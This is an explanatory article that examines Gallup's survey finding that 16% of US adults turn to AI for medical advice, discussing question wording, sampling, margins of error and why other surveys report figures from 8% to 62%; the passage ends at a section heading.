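# How to read Gallup's finding that 16% of Americans get medical advice from AI chatbots

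## What Gallup asked and what it found

On 12 February 2026 the polling company Gallup reported that 16% of US adults turn to artificial intelligence for medical information or advice. In the same survey, 73% said they turn to doctors or other medical professionals at a practice they regularly visit. Both figures appear in Gallup's article *Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice*, which is based on a web survey conducted from 20 to 26 November 2025. Many readers know the 16% figure as a finding about AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answer typed or spoken questions in conversation.

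Gallup is a private, employee-owned analytics and advisory company in Washington, D.C. George Gallup founded it in 1935 as the American Institute of Public Opinion. Within weeks of New Year 2026, several companies announced chatbots made for health questions, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Press reports discussed the Gallup figures alongside those launches, but the respondents had answered the survey before any of these products came out.

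### Who answered

Gallup took its respondents from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 people whom it recruits by dialing random telephone numbers or contacting random addresses. The panel is probability-based, meaning that every household has a known chance of being invited, so Gallup can use the members' answers to estimate those of the whole population. Gallup also weights the answers, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matches the adult population on age, gender, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region.

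Many surveys about AI rely on the cheaper alternative, an opt-in panel of people who volunteered, usually online. They may have followed an advertisement or looked for surveys that pay. Nobody knows how likely any given person was to join the panel, and the usual margin of error calculation requires that probability. Gallup uses opt-in samples for some of its own work, but it reports on its methodology blog that opt-in respondents are more likely to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions and to rush through a questionnaire. Both habits could distort the results of a question about using AI.

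A smaller weakness of surveying a probability-based panel online is that it excludes members without email. Gallup can email about 80,000 of its panel members, which leaves out roughly a fifth of the panel. People without email probably use chatbots less, so excluding them would push the AI figure up slightly. Weighting by age and education should remove part of that effect.

### The eleven shares

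Gallup reported how many adults use each of eleven sources, and how many use none.

| Source of medical information or advice | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Doctors or other medical professionals at a practice they regularly visit | 73% |
| Websites of established medical authorities, such as a well-known hospital or a government health agency | 53% |
| Relatives or friends who work in medicine | 33% |
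| Medical staff at a walk-in clinic or an emergency room | 30% |
| Relatives or friends who do not work in medicine | 20% |
| Medical websites not affiliated with major hospitals or government agencies | 20% |
| Books | 17% |
| AI | 16% |
| Social media | 16% |
| Health reports on TV news | 12% |
| Podcasts | 10% |
| None of the listed sources | 5% |

Respondents could name as many sources as they liked. The eleven shares add up to 300%, so the average adult named three sources. The 16% is the share of adults who named AI, not AI's share of all the sources named, which is 16 out of 300, or about 5%. That second figure is less useful for most purposes because it would fall whenever people named more sources of other kinds, even if just as many of them used AI.

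The table also doesn't show how much the sources' users overlap, though a minimum can sometimes be calculated. Since 95% of adults named at least one source, and the shares for one's own doctor and for the websites of medical authorities add up to 126%, at least 31% of adults must use both. The shares for doctors (73%) and AI (16%) add up to only 89%, so on these totals alone, every AI user might also consult a regular doctor, or none might. Gallup's further analysis, which sorts adults into four groups, suggests that people use AI alongside doctors and hospital websites, so headlines that set "73% ask doctors" against "16% ask AI" can wrongly imply that these are separate groups.

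### How Gallup put the question

Neither the text of Gallup's article nor the press coverage quotes the question word for word. The closest version is in *Where do Americans get their medical advice?* (2026), a slideshow that Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, made from Gallup's charts. Its introduction says the percentages show respondents "indicating which, if any, sources they go to for medical information and advice". Gallup's text has "information or advice" and switches between the verbs "turn to", "use", "consult" and "seek".

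That phrasing suggests a select-all question, in which respondents see one list and tick every answer that applies. But pollsters also use "which, if any" for yes/no batteries, in which respondents must answer yes or no to each item, so Gallup may have used either format.

Question format can change a survey figure by several percentage points. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* describes an experiment from the summer of 2018, in which Pew asked 4,581 US adults about misfortunes that had happened to them or their families. A random half got a checklist, and the other half got yes/no items with the same opening words. The yes/no half reported all twelve misfortunes more often, by 8 percentage points on average. For example, 19% of that half said a health insurance company had denied them coverage, against 13% of the checklist half. Pew judged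 the higher figures more accurate, reasoning that people hide misfortunes more often than they invent them. Pew's explanation for the gap is that people facing a long list tick some of the boxes that apply and move on.

If Gallup used a checklist, 16% may be somewhat low. Adding 8 points would not reliably correct it, because the gaps in Pew's experiment varied a good deal between items, reaching 16 points for the item about being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman. Pew's reason for preferring the higher figures also applies less well to chatbots. Some people may say yes to a question about AI just because it is the easy answer, and a yes/no battery gives them more chances to do so. Pew found that the ranking of items hardly changed between formats, so Gallup's broad order, with doctors far ahead and AI well down the list, is more reliable than any single percentage.

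Gallup's article is also inconsistent about the number of sources. It compares doctors with the "other 10 sources", for a total of 11, which matches the table, but it later describes the last 5% of adults as using "none of the 12 information sources". Gallup may have asked about a twelfth source and left it out of the article, counted the "none" option, or made a mistake. This would change how to read the 16% only if the missing source overlapped with AI, as "search engines" would.

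### What the answer leaves open

The 16% are respondents who chose AI as one of the places they go for medical advice, but the figure doesn't show how often they use it. The question, as published, has no reference period, the stretch of time a survey question covers. Other surveys ask about the past 30 days or the past year, or whether a person has *ever* done something, and each wording includes different people. "Sources they go to" implies a habit, but respondents had to decide for themselves what counts as one. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash once might reasonably have ticked the box or left it empty, and if they ticked it, they counted the same as someone who asks every morning.

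Respondents also had to decide what counts as "medical". The word clearly covers symptoms and drugs, but it may or may not cover a meal plan, a training schedule or coping with a bad week. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a press release about a separate survey that this health organisation ran with Gallup, uses the broader phrase "physical or mental healthcare information or advice". That phrase includes both information, such as the meaning of an unfamiliar word in a laboratory report, and advice, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. Gallup's 16% figure does not separate the two or show what people did with the answers.

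The largest gap concerns the AI search summary, an AI-written answer that a search engine shows above its links whether or not the user asked for it. Google labels its version "AI Overview" and Bing "Copilot Answer". None of the eleven sources Gallup reported is a search engine. If a woman types a question about chest pain into Google, reads the summary and closes the page, she has taken medical information from an AI system, but on Gallup's list she might tick AI, one of the two kinds of website, or nothing.

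Many people are in her position. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,653 US adults in April 2025. It found that 79% were likely to look online for an answer to a question about a symptom or condition, and that 65% of those who search for health information online had seen AI answers at the top of the results. The 65% is a share of online health searchers, not of all adults. If those searchers are treated as the same people as the 79%, as the center does in its own summary, then about 51% of all adults (65% of 79%) had seen such answers.

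About half of adults had already seen an AI summary on a health question, and seven months later 16% told Gallup that they turn to AI for medical information. Even if everyone in that 16% had seen such summaries, about two-thirds of the people who had seen them did not count themselves as going to AI. This comparison between two surveys is rough, but it suggests that most of Gallup's respondents took "AI" to mean a chatbot that they open and ask questions. Gallup writes "AI" when it reports the 16% and uses "AI chatbots" only later, to describe one of its four groups. It is fair to read the figure as a measure of chatbot use, though the published wording does not guarantee it.

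Pollsters can avoid the ambiguity by asking about chatbots and AI search summaries separately. Pew did this with 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half said they use chatbots for any purpose, and 60% said they read the summaries. Another 10% were not sure whether they had read them; people cannot always report on something they didn't ask to see. Pollsters can also count both together. Raynes and Maese include search summaries as one kind of AI tool in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, the April 2026 report on the West Health-Gallup survey, and their headline figure is 25%.

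### How the headlines reworded it

Gallup concluded that "doctors remain the cornerstone of medical information for most Americans". The 73% supports this except for the word "remain", because the article gives only one reading, from November 2025, and no earlier one to compare it with. Gallup also calls the doctor Americans' "first stop" in the article's opening sentence. But going by the available paraphrases, the question was about which sources people go to, so the answers don't show which they go to first. Someone who asks a chatbot one day and a doctor the next would appear in both rows of the table.

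Gallup first changed the wording in its own title, replacing "information or advice" with "advice" and "turn to" with "seek". Medical Economics then changed "seek" to "get" in its headline. "16% of Americans get medical advice from AI chatbots" follows naturally from these changes, but it sounds as if a chatbot told each of these people what to do, when some may only have wanted to know what a word meant.

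Other outlets also commented on how large the figure is. The headline of TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* adds "while only 16% ask AI", and the article infers that "there might not be much of a risk" of people relying on chatbots too heavily. "Only" is fair next to 73%, but less so next to TV news at 12% or podcasts at 10%. It also obscures how many people are involved, which is about 42 million based on West Health's figure of just over 66 million people for a quarter of US adults. The headline refers to patients, but Gallup surveyed adults, 27% of whom did not name a regular doctor or practice as a source. *America's Top 5 Sources for Health Advice* (2026), a summary by the Pennsylvania hospital association HAP, gives no figure for AI. Its list stops at friends and family without medical training, and it mentions chatbots only when describing one of Gallup's four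 groups.

Coverage of the poll changes its meaning most when it treats use as trust. Gallup's article reports no question about trust, but TechTarget calls the doctor "the most trusted source of medical information". *Americans Are Still Reluctant To Trust AI for Health Advice* (Freedman, 2026) describes people as "by and large skeptical of chatbots" and says AI seems to be "a last resort". Freedman also ends the ranking with AI and social media, leaving out the two sources that scored lower.

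The table doesn't show that the 84% who did not name AI distrust it, because many of them had probably never considered using it. About half of US adults don't use chatbots at all. When Gottfried and colleagues asked those people why, the most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Using a source also doesn't mean trusting it. Gallup's *Americans Get Plenty of Health News on TV* found in 2002 that Americans said they got a good deal of medical news from television and other media but gave those reports low marks for credibility. For the April report, Gallup asked people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days a separate question about trust in its health information, and many did not say they trusted it.

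Freedman also puts the survey's size at about 80,000 people. That is the number of panel members Gallup can reach by email, and almost certainly not the number who answered in one week of November. The West Health-Gallup survey drew on the same panel for eight weeks and had just over 5,500 respondents. The text of Gallup's February article does not give a sample size.

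## How precise the 16% is

Gallup surveyed a sample of adults, so the share of all adults who would name AI as a source could be somewhat above or below 16%. Pollsters express this uncertainty as a margin of error, calculated from the sample size. Gallup's article gives neither number, but the panel's usual response rate shows that Freedman's sample size of 80,000 is far too high.

In an FAQ about its panel, Gallup (2022) reports a typical response rate of about 40% for a 15-minute survey open for one week. The November survey was open for seven days. Gallup would have had 80,000 respondents only if every panel member it can email had answered. At a 40% response rate, emailing all of them would have yielded about 32,000 respondents. Gallup sometimes invites the whole panel, typically for studies it funds itself, but more often it draws a smaller sample. The number of respondents is therefore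 unlikely to be much above 32,000 and could be far lower.

### Calculating a margin of error

For a single percentage, the calculation is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(design effect)

Here p is the share as a decimal (0.16) and n is the number of respondents. The first square root is the standard error, which measures how far random samples' results typically fall from the true share. Multiplying it by 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

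With 1,000 respondents and a design effect of 1, the margin of error for Gallup's 16% is 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/1,000), or ±2.3 percentage points. With 5,000 respondents, it is ±1.0. Surveying five times as many people cuts the margin by only a little more than half because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

Pollsters usually print the margin of error for a result of 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, explains this convention. For 1,000 people, this margin would be ±3.1 points. If the design effect really were 1, applying that margin to the 16% would give a range over a third too wide.

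### Recovering the design effect

Gallup's design effect is well above 1 because some respondents count several times as much as others, which makes the result depend more heavily on those few people. Gallup first gives each panel member a base weight that reflects their chance of selection. It then usually adjusts the weights by raking, which matches the sample to the population on one characteristic after another until all of them fit.

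Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* approximates the design effect in the usual way, as 1 plus the square of the weights' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean). If half the respondents had a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the mean would be 1, the standard deviation 0.5 and the design effect 1.25. A sample of 1,000 would then be as precise as a simple random sample of 800.

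Outsiders rarely see the weights, but they can estimate the design effect from a published margin of error. West Health reports a maximum margin of ±2.1 points for the healthcare survey it ran with Gallup, which had 5,660 respondents. A simple random sample of that size would have a maximum margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/5,660), or ±1.3 points. Dividing 2.1 by 1.3 and squaring the result gives a design effect of about 2.6, so the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,200 people.

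This method works only if the pollster included the design effect in the published margin. Many don't, according to *MoE Machine*, an online calculator from the polling firm Langer Research. A result of about 1 for a heavily weighted survey suggests that the pollster left it out.

If the November survey had the same design effect as the healthcare survey, the two illustrations become:

| Assumed respondents | Margin with design effect of 1 | Margin with design effect of 2.6 | Range around 16% | Range in adults |
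|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.3 points | ±3.7 points | 12.3% to 19.7% | 33 to 52 million |
| 5,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.6 points | 14.4% to 17.6% | 38 to 47 million |

The 2.6 comes from a different survey, and Gallup's design effects vary. West Health-Gallup's *Methodology* lists them for a survey of 19,535 adults in summer 2025. In the six states where Gallup used only its panel, they ran from 1.6 to 1.9. The national figure was 3.3, largely because Gallup had surveyed almost as many people in Wyoming (337) as in California (441) and had to weight each state to its actual share of the population. For 1,000 respondents, a design effect of 1.6 would give the 16% a margin of error of ±2.9 points, and 3.3 would give ±4.1.

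Pew gets more precision from a similar number of people. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives ±1.6 points for the 5,119 adults in its February survey on AI, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. Pew invites its panel members in proportions meant to match the population and trims the most extreme weights, so it has less to correct afterwards.

### From a percentage to a number of people

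The 16% is about 42 million people, out of some 265 million adults. The last column of the table converts each end of the range the same way. Even with a perfect sample, "42.4 million" would be too exact, because Gallup rounds to whole percentages. Its 16% could be anything from 15.5% to 16.5%, or 41 to 44 million people.

Percentages based only on AI users are much less precise than percentages based on all adults. If 1,000 people answered the November survey, only about 160 of them named AI. If half of those 160 reported doing something, that 50% would have a margin of error of ±7.7 points before any design effect, and about ±12 with a design effect of 2.6.

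### Why AI, books and social media have no order

Gallup found that 17% of adults use books, 16% AI and 16% social media. Testing whether books are really ahead requires a margin for the gap between two answers, and since the same people answered about both sources, that margin depends on how many named both:

margin for the gap = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n) × √(design effect)

The new term, p₁₂, is the share who named both sources. Gallup hasn't published it for books and AI. If the two uses were unrelated, it would be 0.17 × 0.16, or about 3%. With that overlap and a design effect of 2.6, the gap would have to exceed about 5.2 points among 1,000 respondents, or 2.3 points among 5,000, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The observed gap is 1 point, though before rounding it could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2. A gap this small could be meaningful if nearly everyone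 who used AI also used books, which is unlikely because Gallup's analysis associates the two sources with different groups of people.

AI and social media are tied only after rounding, and either could be slightly ahead. The same problem arose early in the 2016 presidential campaign, when television networks used polling averages to decide which Republican candidates could join their main debates. AAPOR cautioned against the practice because some candidates were a few tenths of a point apart.

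Larger gaps in Gallup's list are more reliable. On the same assumptions, AI's 6-point lead over podcasts is too large to attribute to chance with either 1,000 or 5,000 respondents. Its 4-point lead over TV news would be too large with 5,000 respondents but not with 1,000.

### People without internet access

These margins cover only the random error from drawing a sample. AAPOR points out that no poll has a measurable overall margin of error, because nobody can put an exact figure on the other sources of error.

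One of them is coverage. Gallup ran the November survey on the web, so people who are offline could not take part. For the healthcare survey, Gallup mailed a printed questionnaire to panel members without regular internet access. In its 2022 answers, Gallup says that including such people matters most when a topic may be related to internet use. One of its examples, "access to online resources for health and wellness", is very close to a question about AI and medical advice.

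The possible error from leaving people out is their share of the population multiplied by the difference between them and everyone else. *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026) describes a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 126 of 3,488 respondents, about 4%, answered by telephone instead of online. If Gallup missed 4% of adults and none of them used AI for medical information, 16% of the rest would be 15.4% of all adults. If it missed 20%, roughly the share of its panel without email, the figure would be 12.8%. The second case is extreme, since some people without email on file surely use the internet.

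Both calculations also assume that weighting corrects none of the error. It should correct some, but 80-year-olds who fill in web surveys may not represent those who have never been online.

### People who don't answer

Gallup recruits panel members by telephone every month and by mail three or four times a year, often aiming the mailings at groups the panel has too few of, such as adults under 30. About 10% of the people it approaches join. If 40% of members then answer a survey, the respondents are about 4% of the people originally approached, and counting members who have since left would lower that figure. Pew's equivalent figure, which counts them, is 3%.

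A low response rate biases a result only if the people who answer differ from those who don't in ways that weighting can't correct. Members under 30 leave Gallup's panel more often than average, as do Black and Hispanic members and people with a high school education or less. Gallup can weight the remaining young members up to their share of the population, but it has to assume that they use AI about as much as the ones who left. Members answer surveys for an average payment of around $5, and those willing to do this online may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education. If so, the 16% would be too high, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same error.

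### Careless and false answers

Some people answer without reading the question. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew study that counted respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. In probability-based panels, 1% to 2% did. If 2% of Gallup's respondents had said yes to everything, they would have supplied 2 of the 16 percentage points, and the figure among everyone else would be about 14%. This applies only if Gallup required a yes or no for each source rather than using a select-all list.

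False answers are a much bigger problem in opt-in panels, where people can sign up for many surveys to collect the rewards. In the 2023 study, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of the 16 questions. To join Gallup's panel by mail, a person needs a single-use ID that Gallup has sent to a selected household.

In November 2024, Mercer also asked 11,114 opt-in respondents questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six percent claimed to use Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up, and 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Overall, 18% answered yes to at least one of the questions.

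These answers distort the result more when the behaviour is rarer. Suppose 8% of a sample says yes to everything and the rest answer truthfully. A true rate of 50% would come out at 54%, a true 16% at about 23%, and a true 1% at about 9%. Pew Research Center notes that opt-in surveys have overestimated how many people swallowed bleach to protect themselves against COVID-19. Using AI for medical information is common enough that the error would be proportionally smaller, but several extra points would still matter for a figure of 16%.

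Pollsters can remove many of the false answers. When Mercer dropped everyone who failed a trap question, the share saying yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions fell from 7% to 1%. But matching respondents to voter records raised that share to 12%, because many genuine respondents had declined to give their names and addresses.

A printed margin of error doesn't prove that a sample was random. Harvard Harris Poll (2025) reports ±1.99 points for 2,204 voters from opt-in panels, slightly less than even a simple random sample of that size would have. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel and prints a margin of about 3%. AAPOR says the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls.

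Opt-in surveys could exaggerate how much more young adults use AI for health than older people do. People who give false answers often claim to be under 30 or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers look for respondents in those groups. Before any screening, 10% of Mercer's respondents who gave their age as 18 to 29 said yes to at least 10 of the 15 questions, as did 13% of those who said they were Hispanic.

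## Why other surveys say anything from 8% to 62%

Random error could move Gallup's 16% by a few percentage points, but the gaps between surveys are much wider. In a July 2026 survey, YouGov found that 8% of US adults had turned first to AI for health information. Merck Manuals, a publisher of medical reference works, reported in *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) that 62% had used AI for medical information. The Harris Poll ran that survey for the publisher.

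Pew has published three figures between 8% and 62%. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, found that 22% get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% use chatbots for medical advice. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* found that 34% use them for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 32% had used AI for health in the past year.

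| Survey | Dates | Adults | Panel | What respondents were answering | Reference period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 15–17 July 2026 | 2,494 | Opt-in | Which source they turned to first for health information | Past three months | 8% |
| Gallup | 20–26 Nov 2025 | Not given | Probability-based | Which sources they go to for medical information or advice | None | 16% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 Feb 2026 | 5,119 | Probability-based | Whether they ever use chatbots to get medical advice | None | 20% |
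| Pasquini and colleagues | 20–26 Oct 2025 | 5,111 | Probability-based | How often they get health information from chatbots | None | 22% at least sometimes |
| Raynes and Maese | 27 Oct–22 Dec 2025 | 5,660 | Probability-based | Whether they have used an AI tool or chatbot for healthcare information or advice | None given | 25% |
| KFF | 24 Feb–2 Mar 2026 | 1,343 | Probability-based, plus random prepaid phone numbers | Whether they sought physical or mental health information or advice from AI | Past year | 32% |
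| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Probability-based | Whether they ever use chatbots for each of eight health reasons | None | 34% for at least one |
| Merck Manuals | 26 Feb–2 Mar 2026 | 2,057 | Opt-in | Whether they have used AI tools, including Siri and Google Assistant, for medical information | None given | 62% |

Growth in AI use can't explain this spread. Pew, KFF and Harris all ran surveys between 17 February and 2 March 2026 and got 20%, 32% and 62%. YouGov's 8% is the lowest figure and the most recent.

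The type of panel explains little of the spread either, since the lowest and highest figures both come from opt-in panels. If 8% of the Harris sample had said yes to everything, as in the earlier example, that would have raised a true share of 59% only to 62%. Most of the spread must therefore come from differences in the questions.

### First source or any source

YouGov's respondents could name only the source they turned to first. Search engines got 24%, healthcare professionals 22%, health websites and friends or family 12% each, AI 8%, social media 5% and online forums 2%. Gallup's respondents could name as many sources as they liked. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her migraines every week but always tries Google first wouldn't be in YouGov's 8% but could well be in Gallup's 16%.

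YouGov's question is also the only one of the eight that shows where people go first. Gallup called the doctor Americans' "first stop", but in YouGov's results about as many people go first to search engines as to healthcare professionals.

The same YouGov survey found that 18% had used AI at any point to understand symptoms, but its article is inconsistent about whether that is 18% of Americans or 18% of people who had used AI for health in the past three months. The summary at the top gives the first reading, and the text below gives the second. The second is hard to believe, because understanding symptoms was the most common use on the list, and 58% of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey had asked about symptoms. If the 18% is a share of all adults, at least twice as many people used AI for health as turned to it first.

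### How often counts as use

Pew's October survey asked people how often they get health information from AI chatbots. Seven percent said often or extremely often, 15% sometimes, 18% rarely and 59% never. The headline figure of 22% counts everyone who said at least "sometimes". Including those who said "rarely" gives about 40%, which describes the same answers just as accurately.

The words "at least sometimes" are therefore essential, but they are easy to leave out. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, from an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the 22% as the share who "have used" chatbots to gather health information, but the share who have done so was nearly twice as large.

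A later survey by KFF (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, could be reported in even more ways. Asked how often they use AI tools or chatbots to find health information and advice, 7% said every day, 13% at least once a week, 9% at least once a month, 31% occasionally and 41% never. A journalist could correctly report that 20% do this at least weekly, 29% at least monthly or about 60% at least occasionally. KFF led with the 29% and added that 71% do it never or only occasionally.

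With the same wording, a survey that asks about a longer period should also give a higher figure, because it will count more occasional users. Someone who asks AI a health question every six months has about a one in six chance of having done so in the past 30 days, but has almost certainly done so in the past year.

The wording and the answer options can matter more than the time period, though. Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports that 52% of 490 adults surveyed in June 2025 had used AI for health information at least once in the past year. Eight months later, KFF also asked about the past year and got 32%. Verasight's margin of error of ±5.4 points is too small to explain the gap.

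A likely explanation is that Verasight asked *how often* people had used AI. In its survey, 21% chose "once or twice", and without them the figure would be 31%, almost the same as KFF's. People who have asked a chatbot one question in a year may answer no to a yes-or-no question because they have forgotten or don't think it counts, whereas a frequency scale gives them an answer that fits. None of these pollsters tested this by giving each version to a random half of a sample, so this is an inference. But the lightest users are a large group in all three surveys with frequency scales: 18% of adults in Pew's, 21% in Verasight's and 31% in KFF's.

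### One prompt or eight

Pew's figure was 20% in February, when it asked about medical advice, and 34% in June, when it asked about health reasons. Over those four months, the share of adults who use chatbots for anything rose only from 49% to 51%. Some existing users may have started asking about health, but the change of question probably accounts for most of the difference.

In February, "to get medical advice" was a single item in a list of general uses such as work and entertainment. In June, Pew asked chatbot users to answer yes or no to each of eight health reasons for using chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). The least common was deciding whether to go to a doctor (15% of all adults), and the most common was getting health information quickly (28%). Pew counted anyone who said yes to at least one. Someone who doesn't think of asking about cholesterol results as "medical advice"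 could say no in February and yes to "help understand lab results" in June.

Adding an item can raise a combined figure of this kind but never lower it, and the size of the increase depends on how many people chose the new item and none of the others. The eight shares add up to 172%, so the 34% who gave any reason gave about five each on average. Because of this overlap, the combined figure is only 6 points above the share who gave the most common reason.

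KFF's 32% also combines answers. In its survey, 29% had asked AI about their physical health and 16% about their mental health, so about 13% had done both. Including mental health added only 3 points to the total.

Question format matters too. In the Pew experiment on misfortunes, the share of people reporting each one was 8 points higher on average when they answered yes or no to each item than when they selected all that applied from a list. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) note that respondents in earlier experiments also chose significantly more items in yes/no formats.

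The size of this effect varies widely. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* compares six results. In three, the yes/no items appeared together in a grid, and the differences from a select-all list were only 1.6, 0.8 and 0.05 points. In the other three, respondents answered separate yes/no questions, and the differences were 24, 7.3 and 3.1 points. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports the same pattern, with no difference when both formats used grids. Perhaps people skim a grid much as they skim a checklist.

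Since Gallup hasn't published its format, nobody outside the company can tell whether this effect explains part of the gap between its 16% and the West Health-Gallup survey's 25%. The 9-point gap is within the range of effects in these experiments, but the two surveys also differ in other ways.

### Which tools count

Harris used the broadest definition of AI, with "medical chatbots, ChatGPT, Google Assistant, Siri, or Google Gemini" as examples. Many people had the voice assistants Siri and Google Assistant on their phones years before ChatGPT came out. Someone who once asked Siri about the dose of a children's painkiller could count towards the 62%, but probably wouldn't tell Pew that they use "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". Merck Manuals gives no breakdown by tool, so nobody can subtract the people who used only voice assistants.

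The effect of counting AI search summaries is easier to measure. West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* reports that among people who had asked AI about health in the past 30 days, the most common tools were general conversational ones such as ChatGPT (61%) and AI inside a web search (55%). Respondents could tick both, but 39% did not tick the conversational tools, and a survey limited to chatbots might miss most of those people.

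The same thing happens with AI use in general. In West Health-Gallup's *AI tools used*, 51% of adults had used a conversational tool at some point, close to Pew's figure for chatbots. But only 25% said they had never used any AI tool and 5% didn't know, which leaves the "about 70%" who Raynes and Maese say have used AI for any purpose. Counting search summaries, wearable devices and apps adds about 20 points.

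KFF and YouGov both listed search engines separately from AI tools. In KFF's survey, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year, and KFF points out that many of them may have received AI-written information without looking for it. KFF's 32% therefore probably leaves out most people whose only contact with AI was a search summary.

### Which topics count

Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that 20% of adults use chatbots for medical advice and 20% use them for diet and fitness information. Pew hasn't published how many do both. If a question covered both topics, 20% of adults would say yes if the two groups were identical, and 40% would if they didn't overlap. Including diet and fitness in a question about health could therefore double the result.

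The West Health-Gallup survey counted diet and exercise, which were the most common topic. Harris also counted them, and 26% of its respondents had used AI for advice about nutrition, lifestyle habits or physical activity. The eight reasons Pew listed in June did not mention diet or exercise, although people who said they wanted health information quickly could have had a diet in mind.

The surveys agree much better on a specific use. Six of them have a figure for symptoms:

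| Survey | What people used AI for | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Understanding symptoms, past three months | 18%, if the base is all adults |
| West Health-Gallup | Physical symptoms, past 30 days | 23% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Finding the cause of symptoms, ever | 25% |
| KFF, February–March | Looking up symptoms or health conditions, past year | 27% |
| Merck Manuals | Getting more information about their symptoms | 29% |
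| Ohio State, in CIDRAP | Understanding symptoms before deciding whether to seek care | 32% |

The last figure is calculated from an Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center poll of 1,007 adults. In that poll, 51% said they use AI to make medical decisions, and 62% of those users, or 32% of everyone polled, use it to understand symptoms. Although the Ohio State and Harris totals look surprisingly high next to the others, their figures for symptoms do not. When surveys ask about one concrete task, respondents have less to interpret, and the range shrinks from 54 points to 14.

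### Three levels of use from one panel

The West Health-Gallup survey and Gallup's November survey used the same panel in overlapping weeks, so differences in recruitment or growth over time can't explain much of the gap between them. Between them they give three levels of use:

- 16% name AI as a source they go to for medical information or advice.
- 25% say they have used an AI tool or chatbot for healthcare information or advice.
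- About 40% used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days.

The 40% is calculated from figures that Gallup and West Health published and is not a Gallup headline. There are three ways to reach it.

The first uses the topics people asked about. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, a page in the survey's online data explorer, shows that 24% of respondents had asked AI about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days. According to Raynes and Maese, the same topic accounts for 59% of recent AI health users, meaning adults who used AI for health in the past 30 days. If 24% of adults are 59% of recent users, recent users must be 24/59, or 41%, of adults. The other topics give nearly the same answer:

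| Topic | Share of respondents | Share of recent AI health users | Implied share of adults who are recent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Physical symptoms | 23% | 58% | 40% |
| Medication side effects | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| Interpreting medical information | 18% | 44% | 41% |
| A diagnosis or medical condition | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Mental health or emotional concerns | 10% | 24% | 42% |

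Rounding is enough to explain the variation. Any figure from 39.5% to 40.7% would fit all six rows.

This method works only if the first column is a share of all adults. The data explorer labels it "% of respondents" without giving the number who answered. If Gallup asked only the 70% or so who had ever used AI, recent users would be 40% of that group, or 28% of adults. The data explorer may also leave out people who skipped an item. In West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)*, the percentages are up to 3 points higher than those in West Health's press release for the same answers. Correcting for a similar omission here would lower the 40% by only a point or so, much less than the drop to 28% if the column covers only people who had ever used AI.

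The second method, which doesn't depend on that column, uses Gallup's estimate that 14 million adults, or 14% of recent users, skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of information from AI. That implies 100 million recent users, or 38% of some 265 million adults. Because the 14 million and the 14% are both rounded, the share could be anywhere from 35% to 41%. If recent users were only 28% of adults, 14% of them would be about 10 million people, not 14 million.

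The third method is to count respondents. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* has a sample size of 2,407, or 42.5% of the survey's 5,660 respondents. Its question about skipped visits went to recent users. West Health-Gallup's *Comfort sharing physical health issues with AI tools* has a sample size of 5,633, almost the entire survey.

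These counts are unweighted, so 42.5% is probably a little high. In KFF's survey from February and March, 34% of the people interviewed had used AI for health, but weighting lowered that to 32%. In Pew's June survey, weighting lowered the figure from 37% to 34%. A similar adjustment would bring the West Health-Gallup figure to about 40%.

### Why the 25% is not a 30-day figure

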